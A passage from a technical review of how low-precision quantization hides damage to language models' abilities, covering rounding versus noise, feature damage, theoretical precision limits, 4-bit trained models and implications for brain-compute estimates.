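| Rounding to 3 bits after rotation | 0.980 | 0.694 |

Rounding to 3 bits destroyed the copying ability, while noise of the same size left about two-thirds of it. Randomizing the signs of the rounding errors had nearly the same effect as using Gaussian noise, so the damage must come from the pattern of signs across coordinates. In a further test, the researchers randomized only some of the signs. The model kept 73% of its copying accuracy with the real signs, 85% with a quarter randomized, 89% with half and 95% with all of them, about the same as with Gaussian noise.

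This experiment refutes the formula for coarse rounding, but the damage wasn't hidden, since rounding to 3 bits raised the median perplexity from 21.6 to about 1,311. Milder settings give better evidence of hidden damage. Where perplexity had risen by 20% to 50%, the models kept 96% of their copying accuracy but only 55% of their retrieval accuracy.

Not every model collapses at 3 bits. Qwen2.5-32B kept 98% of its copying accuracy at 3 bits and failed only at 2 bits, where it kept 9% with rounding and 87% with matched noise.

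The number of values that share a scale also determines whether rounding error behaves like noise. The next table shows the perplexity after rounding divided by the perplexity after matched noise, as a median over 12 models. A ratio of 1 means the two do equal harm.

| Values that share a scale | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, across tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| All coordinates of one token | 1.00 | 2.25 | 37.36 |
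| All coordinates of all tokens | 31.27 | 655.59 | 856.30 |

Quantization error acts like noise even at 3 bits if each coordinate has its own scale, but not even at 8 bits if all coordinates share one. Sathyanarayanan and Xu trace the explanation to Bennett, who showed in 1948 that error acts like noise only if the quantization step is small compared with the variation of the signal. An outlier makes the step too large for the other values that share its scale.

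### The deadzone and the crest factor

Rounding errors correlate with the signal mainly because of the deadzone, the band within half a step of zero where rounding turns every value into zero. The error on each of these values is the value with its sign reversed, so rounding subtracts part of the signal. Random noise leaves the signal in place and adds something unrelated to it.

The crest factor helps to predict how much of the signal disappears. It is the largest value in a vector divided by the root mean square, a measure of typical size. At 4 bits without clipping, the step is the largest value divided by 7, so

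half a step = (crest factor ÷ 14) × root mean square

In Llama-3.2-3B, the input to each block's down-projection layer has an average crest factor of 27.2. At 4 bits, half a step is then about 1.9 times the typical size of a value, so most values round to zero. Across the models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested, 93% to 98% of the values in this input rounded to zero, and those values held 19% to 31% of the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values).

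After rotation, the values roughly follow a bell curve. The crest factor falls to between 3.5 and 3.9, and half a quantization step falls to about a quarter of a typical value's size. About a fifth of the values still round to zero, but they hold only 0.5% of the energy. The rest of the error comes from rounding other values up or down, and it has no consistent direction.

To test whether rotation also makes the damage more like that of noise, Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the input of every linear layer. Without rotation, at 6 bits, matched noise did only 54% as much harm to copying as real rounding in Llama-3.2-3B, and 47% in Qwen3-1.7B. After rotation, at 4 bits, matched noise did 81% to 121% as much harm as rounding in five models. The change was less complete for retrieval, where noise still did only 59% as much harm in Llama-3.2-3B and 63% in Gemma-2-2B.

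They also report that, without rotation at 4 bits, the deadzone alone reproduced all the damage to retrieval. This is weak evidence, because the models had already collapsed and every kind of error gave the same score. At 6 bits, where the results are more informative, the deadzone alone did 54% as much damage to retrieval as the full error in Llama-3.2-3B and 125% as much in Qwen3-1.7B. The second figure can exceed 100% because parts of an error can partly offset each other.

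Once rotation has removed most of the deadzone, the size of the error matters more than its bias. Stochastic rounding removes the bias by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer level more likely, so that the average error is zero. But it also roughly doubles the variance of the error, and it lowered retrieval accuracy by a further 6 to 22 percentage points in the four models tested.

The crest factor can warn of lost ability but doesn't measure it. Without rotation, Llama-3.2-3B lost more of its signal's energy in the deadzone than Qwen3-1.7B did. But at equal perplexity, only Qwen3-1.7B clearly recalled less from documents without rotation than with it, by about 6 percentage points. Gemma-2-2B had a borderline loss of 4 points, and the other two models had none.

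### When noise does more harm than rounding

The result reversed on closed-book questions. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded rotated activations to 4 bits without clipping, then replaced the rounding error with noise. Llama-3.2-3B had originally answered 777 of the 2,000 questions correctly, and Qwen3-1.7B 499.

| Error in the activations | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: answers lost | Qwen3-1.7B: perplexity | Qwen3-1.7B: answers lost |
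|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | 8.84 | 227 | 11.99 | 211 |
| Gaussian noise | 8.94 | 506 | 11.84 | 247 |

Gaussian noise with the same total power as the rounding error removed more than twice as many known answers in Llama as real rounding did, at almost the same perplexity. In Qwen, the noise removed slightly more answers than rounding, even though perplexity was lower with the noise. With its signs randomized, the real rounding error removed 242 answers in Llama and 226 in Qwen, about as many as with its original signs, so the signs did not cause the difference in this test. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that real rounding does less harm because of how its error is distributed across coordinates, which the Gaussian noise does not reproduce. They ran this test on only two models, and the difference was large only in Llama.

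Models with equal perplexity can therefore be damaged to different degrees. Real rounding did more harm than expected from its perplexity in the unrotated Qwen3-1.7B, and less harm than noise of nearly equal perplexity in the rotated Llama. Adding random noise to a network to estimate how many bits of precision it needs could give too high or too low a number.

Different parts of a single rounding error can also harm different abilities. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers rounded only the down-projection inputs that their software could not fully rotate, and applied the parts of the error separately. The deadzone part raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.14 but did not reduce retrieval from a list of 16 pairs. The error on values outside the deadzone raised perplexity only to 8.04 but reduced retrieval by 7.7 percentage points. With 64 pairs, each part reduced retrieval by about 2 points.

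Tuning a method to minimise perplexity can harm abilities that perplexity doesn't measure well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained a rotation for Qwen3-4B on next-token prediction, and perplexity improved from 10.29 to 9.73. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 2.6 points, but retrieval of random tokens fell by 6.2 points. The fall may matter little in practice, since random-token retrieval predicted performance on natural tasks less well than perplexity did.

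### How the same rounding error affects different tasks

These experiments concern activations. When Zhou and colleagues rounded only the weights, they found that the harm also depends on the text. A rounding error in a weight affects the output only when an activation multiplies it, so an identical error can do little on one task and a lot on another. They measure the ratio of signal to error in each layer's output, in decibels, and split it into three parts:

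signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors. S is how strongly the task's activations act on the original weights, and N is how strongly they act on the errors. For a given quantized model, M is the same on every task. The differences Zhou and colleagues found between Wikipedia text, HellaSwag and GSM8K came from S and especially N.

Removing bits mainly lowers M, but the choice of method also affects N. At 3 bits, SpQR had the highest ratio because its errors were smaller and the activations acted on them less. AWQ's errors were also fairly small, but they lay in directions the activations used more, which cancelled part of the advantage.

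The ratio is a good guide to which of two settings loses more. It agreed with benchmark retention in 98% of 177 comparisons between settings that differed only in bits, and in 87% to 89% of comparisons between settings that differed only in method. For models of different sizes, the ratio's value for a typical output coordinate gave the right order in 88% to 89% of comparisons, but calculating it from total signal energy and total error energy did so in only 48%, no better than chance.

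### Internal features that change while perplexity improves

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) looked for changes inside a model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

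Duan took an SAE made for the original model and applied it, unchanged, to the original and the quantized model as they read the same text. A feature "survived" if its activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. It was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9 and "damaged" below 0.5. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B with rounded weights, counting only features active on more than one token in 1,000:

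| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 6% even though 18.7% of the active features had degraded. But the model was probably not running correctly. Duan measured its full-precision perplexity on WikiText-2 as 459, or 46 with more context, whereas Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on the same dataset. They began every passage with a start-of-text marker. If Duan didn't, that might explain part of the gap. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about a model that works normally. The feature results may be unrepresentative too, because Duan recorded them in the setup that gave 459.

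The amount of damage also depends on the cut-off and the layer. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, 62% of features survived 6-bit rounding at a cut-off of 0.9, but 80% would have survived at 0.8. At an earlier layer, almost 100% survived even at 0.9.

Duan found that SAE features with a high peak activity survived best. When the other statistics were equal, rarer features survived slightly better than common ones. This doesn't contradict the closed-book evidence that quantization tends to remove rare facts, because an SAE feature is not a stored fact.

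Whether such damage matters depends on the purpose. People who study a model's features to check its safety need those features to mean the same thing in the quantized copy that users run. For an estimate of how many bits intelligence needs, changed features matter only if the model has lost an ability, as with flipped answers. The model may keep the ability because its later layers can still work with a degraded feature, or because they respond to a combination of features that has barely changed. Duan did not test whether the degraded features affected any task.

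Sathyanarayanan and Xu provide some evidence that changes in features can cause damage. When they restored the 256 most damaged features in a quantized model to their original values, perplexity fell by more than half. Restoring 256 random features lowered it by 5%. The most damaged features were also largely the most active ones, which would explain part of the difference. They measured only perplexity, so the test can't show whether changes in features matter when perplexity stays the same.

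Measurements of a model's internal activations can also miss damage. In one test, a standard score for the similarity between two sets of activations was still 0.916 out of 1 after rounding multiplied perplexity by more than seven million. Across 1,080 comparisons of rounding with matched noise, the more harmful version had the higher similarity score about half the time.

### What theory proves about fixed precision

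Experiments cover only particular models, but theorists have studied what any transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models, can compute when its numbers have few bits. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) considered three tasks: adding two whole numbers, adding a list of them, and multiplying two.

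The theoretical analysis covers networks that have a fixed number of layers, read numbers a few digits at a time and write the answer directly, without intermediate steps. It gives the width such a network needs, meaning how many numbers each layer uses per token, in two cases. With "constant precision", each number inside the network has the same number of bits however long the problem is. With "logarithmic precision", the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

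| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | A width proportional to n² is enough | A fixed width is enough |
| Adding k numbers of n digits | No polynomial width is enough | A fixed width is enough |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | No polynomial width is enough | A width proportional to n² is enough |

"No polynomial width" means that the network must fail on some large enough problem if its width grows only as a power of the problem's size n, such as n³ or n¹⁰.

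The proof uses the majority problem, which is to decide whether more than half of a string of bits are ones. Earlier work had shown that a constant-precision transformer of polynomial size can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can. These are polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that they cannot solve majority. A transformer that could add arbitrarily long lists of numbers could solve majority by adding up the bits and checking whether the total exceeds half their number. A constant-precision transformer of polynomial size therefore cannot add such lists. Feng and colleagues prove the result for multiplication by a similar argument.

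The limit comes from counting, because a 4-bit number has only 16 values and can't hold a running total of 1,000 ones. The network would have to spread the total over several numbers and carry between them, which takes more neurons. Logarithmic precision avoids this because the numbers gain bits as the totals grow.

Attention has a similar problem. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), constant precision prevents a model from attending evenly to an input of unlimited length. For example, if the smallest positive value on the grid is 1/16, a model that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens should give each a weight of 0.01, which rounds to zero.

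### Why the theorems give no bit count

Feng and colleagues use 4-bit and 8-bit formats as examples of constant precision and 32-bit floating point as an example of logarithmic precision, since the logarithm of an input length of about 100,000 tokens is roughly on that scale. The analogy is loose because a 32-bit format also has a fixed number of bits, so the impossibility result applies to it too, but only for much longer problems. The theorems describe how the necessary model size grows with the problem. They do not show that 4 bits are too few, or that 16 are enough, for a given model on problems of a given length.

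The assumptions also require more rounding than ordinary quantization does. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) describes a fixed-precision model in which the network rounds the result of every operation to the same small set of values. A W4A16 model can keep running totals at 16 bits or more, and even 4-bit arithmetic usually sums products at higher precision.

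Feng and colleagues trained small transformers at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Both could add two 32-digit numbers with over 94% accuracy, but when adding three binary numbers, the 16-bit networks' accuracy dropped sharply between 7 and 10 digits. This is not a direct test of their theorems, because the theorem does not rule out this task at low precision: a network can add the first two numbers and then the third. The 16-bit networks probably failed to learn a procedure they could have carried out.

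A second experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits using AWQ. On sums of three decimal numbers, accuracy fell by up to nearly 20% as the numbers got longer. This is evidence that 4-bit weights can harm arithmetic done without intermediate steps, but rounding errors in a trained model would explain the drop, so it doesn't show a limit on what 4-bit networks can compute.

*Every Bit Counts* (2026) gives an exact precision threshold for transformers with one layer. On one version of the task of checking whether two inputs are equal, such a transformer can succeed with p bits of precision, but none can with p − 1. The paper goes too far in presenting this as an explanation of the losses seen in quantized models, because language models can divide such a comparison among dozens of layers.

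### Intermediate steps can replace precision

The impossibility results assume that the model writes few or no intermediate steps. Under this assumption, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) shows that a fixed-precision transformer can recognise exactly the patterns that can be described in a simple logic that refers to what occurred earlier in the text and has no unlimited counting. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a constant-precision transformer stays within AC⁰ even if the number of intermediate steps grows with the logarithm of the input length.

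This limit disappears if the model can take enough steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that one transformer with a fixed number of weights and a fixed number of bits per weight can carry out any computation that a computer can. The transformer uses its own output as memory, much as a person with a small working memory can multiply long numbers on paper. Its context window, the recent text it can see, has to grow with the memory the computation needs, but its numbers need no extra bits.

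This proves only that suitable weights exist. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a similar transformer and notes that a real one would not necessarily learn to work this way. The extra steps also require more operations, as they do in quantized reasoning models that write longer chains.

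## Models trained for low precision and models as served to users

Most of the losses described so far occurred in networks that were trained at 16 bits and rounded only afterwards, so some of the damage may come from that mismatch rather than from low precision itself. Since 2025, several developers have trained large models with 4-bit rounding, either from the start or in the final stages. Some have also tested a full-precision version of the same model.

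### Strong models without a twin

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the experts hold more than 90% of the weights. OpenAI rounded these to MXFP4 during post-training, the stage that teaches reasoning and tool use. MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per weight, including its shared scales. The other weights are stored at higher precision, so the published files average about 4.5 bits per weight for the larger model and 5.3 for the smaller.

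Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% on the 2025 AIME problems and 90.0% on MMLU, but only 16.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored 23.4%. On a translated version of MMLU, it trailed o4-mini by 2.8 points in French, 8.4 in Yoruba and 9.0 in Swahili. Low precision could produce this pattern by removing rare knowledge and weakening ability in less common languages. But a fairly small model trained mainly on English, science and code would probably show it at 16 bits too, and OpenAI attributes the factual errors to size. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its other models, and that comparison can't determine whether low precision contributed. The main results also include no test of long inputs, although the models accept 131,072 tokens.

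Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, expected ordinary rounding to do serious damage to Kimi K2 Thinking, so it used quantization-aware training during post-training, with INT4 weights in the experts and unrounded activations. According to the company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, reasoning models write very long outputs and often perform much worse when quantized. Artificial Analysis (2025) puts the trillion-weight model at about 594 GB, or roughly 4.8 bits per weight.

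K2 Thinking scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, and can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. This suggests that errors from 4-bit weights do not necessarily build up enough to ruin long tasks. But Moonshot reports every score at INT4, so there are no higher-precision scores for comparison. The closest relative, K2 Instruct, has the same architecture and 8-bit weights, but it isn't a reasoning model, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of precision.

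Newer releases round more of the computation. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in MXFP4, activations in an 8-bit format, and a context of about a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another model family with 4-bit experts, which DeepSeek trained for this format during post-training. The larger model's base version scored 55.2% on a verified set of SimpleQA questions and 51.5% on LongBench-V2, a test with long inputs. Those scores predate post-training, so they don't show whether the change to 4 bits reduced knowledge or long-context ability.

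These releases are good evidence that a network with 4 or 5 bits per weight can reason well and work through long tasks. They don't rule out some loss from the lower precision, because an otherwise identical 16-bit network might have scored higher or stored more rare facts.

### Retraining a model after rounding

Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, compared four versions of each of several NVIDIA models. NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format in which 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, for a total of about 4.5 bits per number. One version was the 16-bit original and another had only been rounded. A third went through ordinary quantization-aware training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of example texts. The last learned by distillation, in which the 4-bit model learns to match the original's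 probabilities by minimising KL divergence. These are some of the scores in percent:

| Model and test | 16-bit | Rounding only | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B, AIME 2025 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B, GPQA-Diamond | 64.0 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
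| AceReason 7B, AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

In the largest model, distillation recovered almost all of the 13.7 points lost to rounding on AIME, so most of that loss did not come from a limit on what 4 bits can hold. It recovered only about half of the loss on GPQA-Diamond. On a long-context reasoning test, a 30-billion-weight model scored 35.9% at 16 bits, 31.3% after rounding and 34.3% after distillation. The recovered scores are probably a little too high, because Xin and colleagues tested up to ten saved versions of each model and kept the one with the best average on these same benchmarks.

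Ordinary training made AceReason much worse than rounding alone did. The model had gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning, and Xin and colleagues retrained it on older example solutions, which can overwrite that skill. A poor score after quantization-aware training may therefore reflect the training data rather than the number of bits.

AceReason also recovered its mathematics score when the distillation texts contained only code, reaching 62.0% on AIME, the same as with both code and mathematics. The 4-bit model had probably kept most of its mathematical ability and needed its weights readjusted more than it needed to relearn mathematics.

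Someone choosing by perplexity would have picked the wrong method here. On held-out text, the 49-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 1.50 both at 16 bits and after ordinary 4-bit training, and 1.52 after distillation. But the KL divergence from the original was 0.311 after ordinary training and 0.004 after distillation. Ordinary training preserved the average quality of the predictions but changed many of them.

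### The broadest comparison with a twin

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, has the widest set of tests on a released 4-bit model and its twin. Super has 120 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Its experts use 4 bits for both weights and activations, so it tests 4-bit arithmetic as well as storage. NVIDIA kept more sensitive parts, such as the output layer, at higher precision, and the candidate versions averaged 4.8 to 4.9 bits per weight. Lightning has 30 billion weights and uses 4 bits only for the weights of the experts and the output layer. NVIDIA used distillation to repair some of the damage from rounding. These are some of the scores in percent:

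| Test | Super, 16-bit | Super, 4-bit | Lightning, 16-bit | Lightning, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.1 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 60.7 | 62.8 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 89.5 | 89.9 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Factual questions (AA-Omniscience) | 26.2 | 25.9 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 68.6 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
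| Multilingual questions (MMLU-ProX) | 76.9 | 73.8 | – | – |

NVIDIA's headline figure for Super is a median recovery of 99.62% across 36 benchmarks, where recovery is the 4-bit score divided by the 16-bit score. The median doesn't depend on how bad the worst results are, so the 4-bit model could still be substantially worse at one ability.

The loss of 3.15 points on MMLU-ProX is probably real. NVIDIA tested 16 candidate 4-bit versions, made from an early and a final version of Super, and all scored 1.8 to 4.0 points below their 16-bit originals. Distillation did not consistently reduce the loss. Translation from English was almost unaffected, with COMET scores of 84.80 and 84.76, so a translation test alone would not have shown the loss.

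The other clear loss was on MRCR, a test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens in which the model must pick the right passage from several similar ones. Super's 4-bit configurations scored 2.7 to 3.6 points below the 16-bit model, a gap of 3.6 to 5 standard errors. Keeping the attention projections, which compute queries, keys and values, at 16 bits did not prevent the loss. The headline median excludes MRCR, and the two long-input tests it includes showed no clear loss.

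Smaller differences are hard to interpret. Super gained 5.8 points on GDPval, a set of workplace tasks, although rounding is unlikely to improve a model's performance on them. Lightning lost about 6% of its correct factual answers and 5% of its score on long documents. This fits the earlier evidence that smaller models lose more knowledge, but some of the loss may be due to chance.

Average output length can also mislead when it excludes unfinished runs. NVIDIA reports that the 4-bit Super wrote only 0.44% more tokens overall than the original, but this excludes Terminal-Bench runs that the agent didn't complete, a few of which reached about 700,000 tokens each. When NVIDIA included the unfinished runs, the 4-bit model's average output on that benchmark was 15.7% longer than the original's.

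Even this comparison would not show any ability lost to rounding the KV cache, because NVIDIA gave the 16-bit twins an 8-bit cache too.

### Learning in 4 bits from the start

When only the last part of training uses 4 bits, a model still does most of its learning at higher precision. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA instead trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit arithmetic throughout most of the network. This rounds the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, as well as the weights and activations. NVIDIA also trained a matching model in 8-bit floating point.

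The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the twin's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, against 62.62% for the twin. It was 2.3 points better on multilingual tests and 2.9 points worse on code, a gap NVIDIA suspects is noise. These results show that a network can acquire about as much knowledge and skill when most of its training arithmetic is 4-bit. They don't show how well the model runs at 4 bits, because NVIDIA tested both versions with 16-bit arithmetic.

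Only part of the training used 4-bit numbers, and the rest needed more precision. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers at 16 bits, along with attention and the token tables. It summed products at higher precision and stored a 32-bit master copy of every weight. When NVIDIA rounded every linear layer to 4 bits, training failed.

Later runs extended the method to larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a loss gap of less than 1% for a model with 3 billion active weights and less than 0.6% for one with 8 billion. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion weights, NVIDIA replaced the twin with a test that took less compute. At three points in a training run of 20 trillion tokens, it copied the model, switched the copy to 16 bits and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The average gap in training loss was below 0.4%. The test doesn't show what the model would have learned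 from 20 trillion tokens at 16 bits.

A lower loss doesn't always bring better benchmark scores. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA switched a model from 4 to 8 bits late in training. The loss fell, but none of the benchmarks showed a sustained gain. The extra precision may have been unnecessary, or it may have helped with something the benchmarks did not measure.

Low precision can also make learning slower. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) compares 4-bit and 16-bit training of the gpt-oss-20b architecture. Plain MXFP4 needed 20% more steps to reach the target loss. A method that stops weights from jumping back and forth between neighbouring grid levels cut the increase to 5%. The run was short, though, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) states that its comparison of training recipes does not cover larger production runs or post-training.

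Although Ultra was trained in 4 bits, it could still lose accuracy when rounded later. NVIDIA first produced a 16-bit post-trained model and then rounded it for release. In a trial on an intermediate version, six of the seven benchmarks showed no clear difference between 4.85 and 7.19 bits per weight. The exception was AA-LCR, the long-document test, where the model scored 62.3% at 4.85 bits, 64.7% at 5.03 and 65.0% at 7.19. The 5.03-bit version raised certain layers to 8 bits, so which layers got the extra bits mattered more than the total number of bits.

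Nemotron models also contain Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text that the model updates and rounds again at every token. In Nemotron 3 Super, storing this summary at 16 bits instead of 32, with ordinary rounding, lowered accuracy by about 1% and made outputs 10% longer. Stochastic rounding removed nearly all of this damage, and with it even 8-bit integers lengthened outputs by only 1.3%. Ordinary rounding can push the summary in the same direction thousands of times, whereas the random errors from stochastic rounding tend to cancel. The precision a stored number needs therefore depends partly on how often the system rewrites it.

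### Different files and different hosts

Most people who run models at home use a file that someone other than the developer has quantized. Singh and colleagues found more than 81 million downloads of one Llama 3.2 collection on Ollama, where the 3-billion-weight version is a 4-bit file by default. They know of no standard model card that lists scores for such files beside the original's, so users often choose a model by its 16-bit scores and then run a quantized version. Files in the same format can also differ in quality, as with the two Q2_K versions of one Llama model that lost different shares of their definitions.

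Large models can also have several 4-bit versions. The official release of Kimi K2.6 has 4-bit weights and unrounded activations. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* is a conversion of that release to another format that also rounds activations to 4 bits. It scored 89.05% on MMLU, compared with 89.62% for the official release. On MMLU at least, this is a small drop for a large change in arithmetic, but neither version is a full-precision baseline. NVIDIA has also published an NVFP4 version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had trained for MXFP4.

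Two hosts can run the same file at different precisions. NVIDIA's 4-bit release of Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 4-bit arithmetic on the company's Blackwell chips. The older Hopper chips can't do this, so they combine the same 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Using more bits doesn't always help. NVIDIA found that simply converting the 4-bit weights to 8-bit floating point ruined the model's accuracy. Each NVFP4 weight is a 4-bit value multiplied by scales, and a single 8-bit number can't always hold the product accurately. A host that made this conversion would have a bad "8-bit" model because of the conversion, not because 8 bits are too few to run the model well.

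Many differences between hosts have nothing to do with precision. The gpt-oss models use a particular chat format, and OpenAI says that using it correctly is critical. For example, a host should remove the model's reasoning about earlier questions before sending it the next one. Moonshot warns that K2 Thinking may score lower in the company's own chat service than on the published benchmarks, because the service gives the model fewer tools and fewer turns to use them. When Moonshot announced K3, it was still working with outside hosts to align technical details (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

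A low score from one host is therefore weak evidence against 4-bit weights. When developers finish training a model with 4-bit weights, every host may start from the same rounded weights, so comparing hosts doesn't measure how much the rounding lowers scores. That would require running a full-precision version of the same model under the same conditions.

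## What the evidence implies for precision in brain-compute estimates

A brain has no full-precision version to compare it with, so anyone estimating the computing power needed to match a brain has to choose the number of bits some other way. Hidden losses in quantized language models matter most to people who based that choice on such models.

### Where precision enters the estimates

Carlsmith gets the figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses (arriving nerve impulses) per second by multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, so one addition can represent it. The bits that addition needs depend on how many different strengths and voltages stand out from the noise. Carlsmith collects several estimates:

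- Koch (1999) gives 6 to 7 bits for variables such as a neuron's voltage, because noise leaves no more than about 100 distinct levels.
- Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, give at least 4.7 bits for a synapse.
- Zador (2019) suggests a few bits for the strength of a synapse.
- Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) cite evidence for 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits per synapse.
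- Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) suggest that some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths, which is 1 bit.

Carlsmith's own guess, that 8 bits would be adequate, is higher than every figure in this list.

The 4.7-bit figure comes from electron-microscope images of rat hippocampus, in which Bartol and colleagues found single nerve fibres that had formed two or more synapses on the same branch of a neuron. These synapses have had the same history of signals, so differences in their size show how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size, which is closely related to strength. 4.7 bits means about 26 distinguishable sizes. That count depends on the threshold for telling sizes apart, which was set so that an ideal observer would classify a size correctly 69% of the time. Requiring the sizes to be twice as far apart would leave 13, or 3.7 bits.

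*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower estimate of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per dendritic spine, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states. Dendritic spines are the small bumps on neurons where many synapses sit. For spine volume in rat hippocampus, the paper reports 2.7 to 2.8 bits, compared with 2.7 to 4.7 in earlier work, and attributes the difference to the method of estimating information.

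These figures describe what a synapse stores, and adding up a neuron's inputs may need more precision. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets about 200 spikes in 20 milliseconds. If each synapse has a 5-bit strength, the exact total of those inputs can need 13 bits. Koch's estimate suggests that the neuron's voltage preserves only 6 or 7 of those bits. Quantized networks often similarly use 4-bit weights and wider running totals.

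### Which estimates rely on quantized networks

Carlsmith's list contains measurements of neurons and theories about them, but no results from quantized networks. A flaw in how people test language models therefore doesn't weaken the support for the 8-bit guess.

Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, also argued from what a synapse stores. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019), he told Carlsmith that budgeting 100 full-precision FLOPs per spike was pretty pessimistic. A synapse probably holds so little state that far fewer bits could encode it, and one full-precision operation is worth many 4-bit ones. He thought 1 to 100 lower-precision operations per spike sounded about right. A budget above one operation leaves room for timing effects, such as recent spikes changing a synapse's chance of releasing its transmitter. This estimate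 is an expert's intuition, and Pearlmutter also said that nobody knows how much detail a brain model needs.

Multiplying 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second by 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is also the range Carlsmith finds plausible for the whole brain.

Jacob Cannell does rely partly on artificial networks. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, assumes 8 bits for the more precise synapses and gives three reasons:

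- Deep-learning research suggests that networks need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn effectively.
- Measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, including those of Bartol and colleagues, suggest an average of about 5 bits.
- At around 8 bits, a digital multiplier starts to need fewer components than an analogue one.

Cannell adds that a trained network may need far fewer bits to run than to learn, but does not use the lower number. The hidden losses in quantized models come from running a trained network, so they hardly affect the choice of 8 bits. If anything, they suggest that running one takes more bits than Cannell supposed.

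These findings do affect the argument that a machine matching the brain could run at 4 bits because neural networks run well at that precision. The evidence that networks do so has often been narrow. *Discovering Low-Precision Networks Close to Full-Precision Networks for Efficient Inference* (McKinstry, 2020) presents results from a brain-inspired computing group as evidence that 4 bits suffice for classification. The group trained networks with 4-bit weights and activations, and most matched or beat their 32-bit originals on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories. These results support the claim about classification but don't extend to general intelligence, because ImageNet doesn't test recall of rare facts, understanding of long documents or multi-step reasoning.

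### How much hardware the discount saves

Precision does not change the number of operations in an estimate. A model that needs 10¹⁵ additions per second needs that many whether each addition uses 4 bits or 16. Using fewer bits reduces the hardware needed to perform them, and this reduction is the precision discount.

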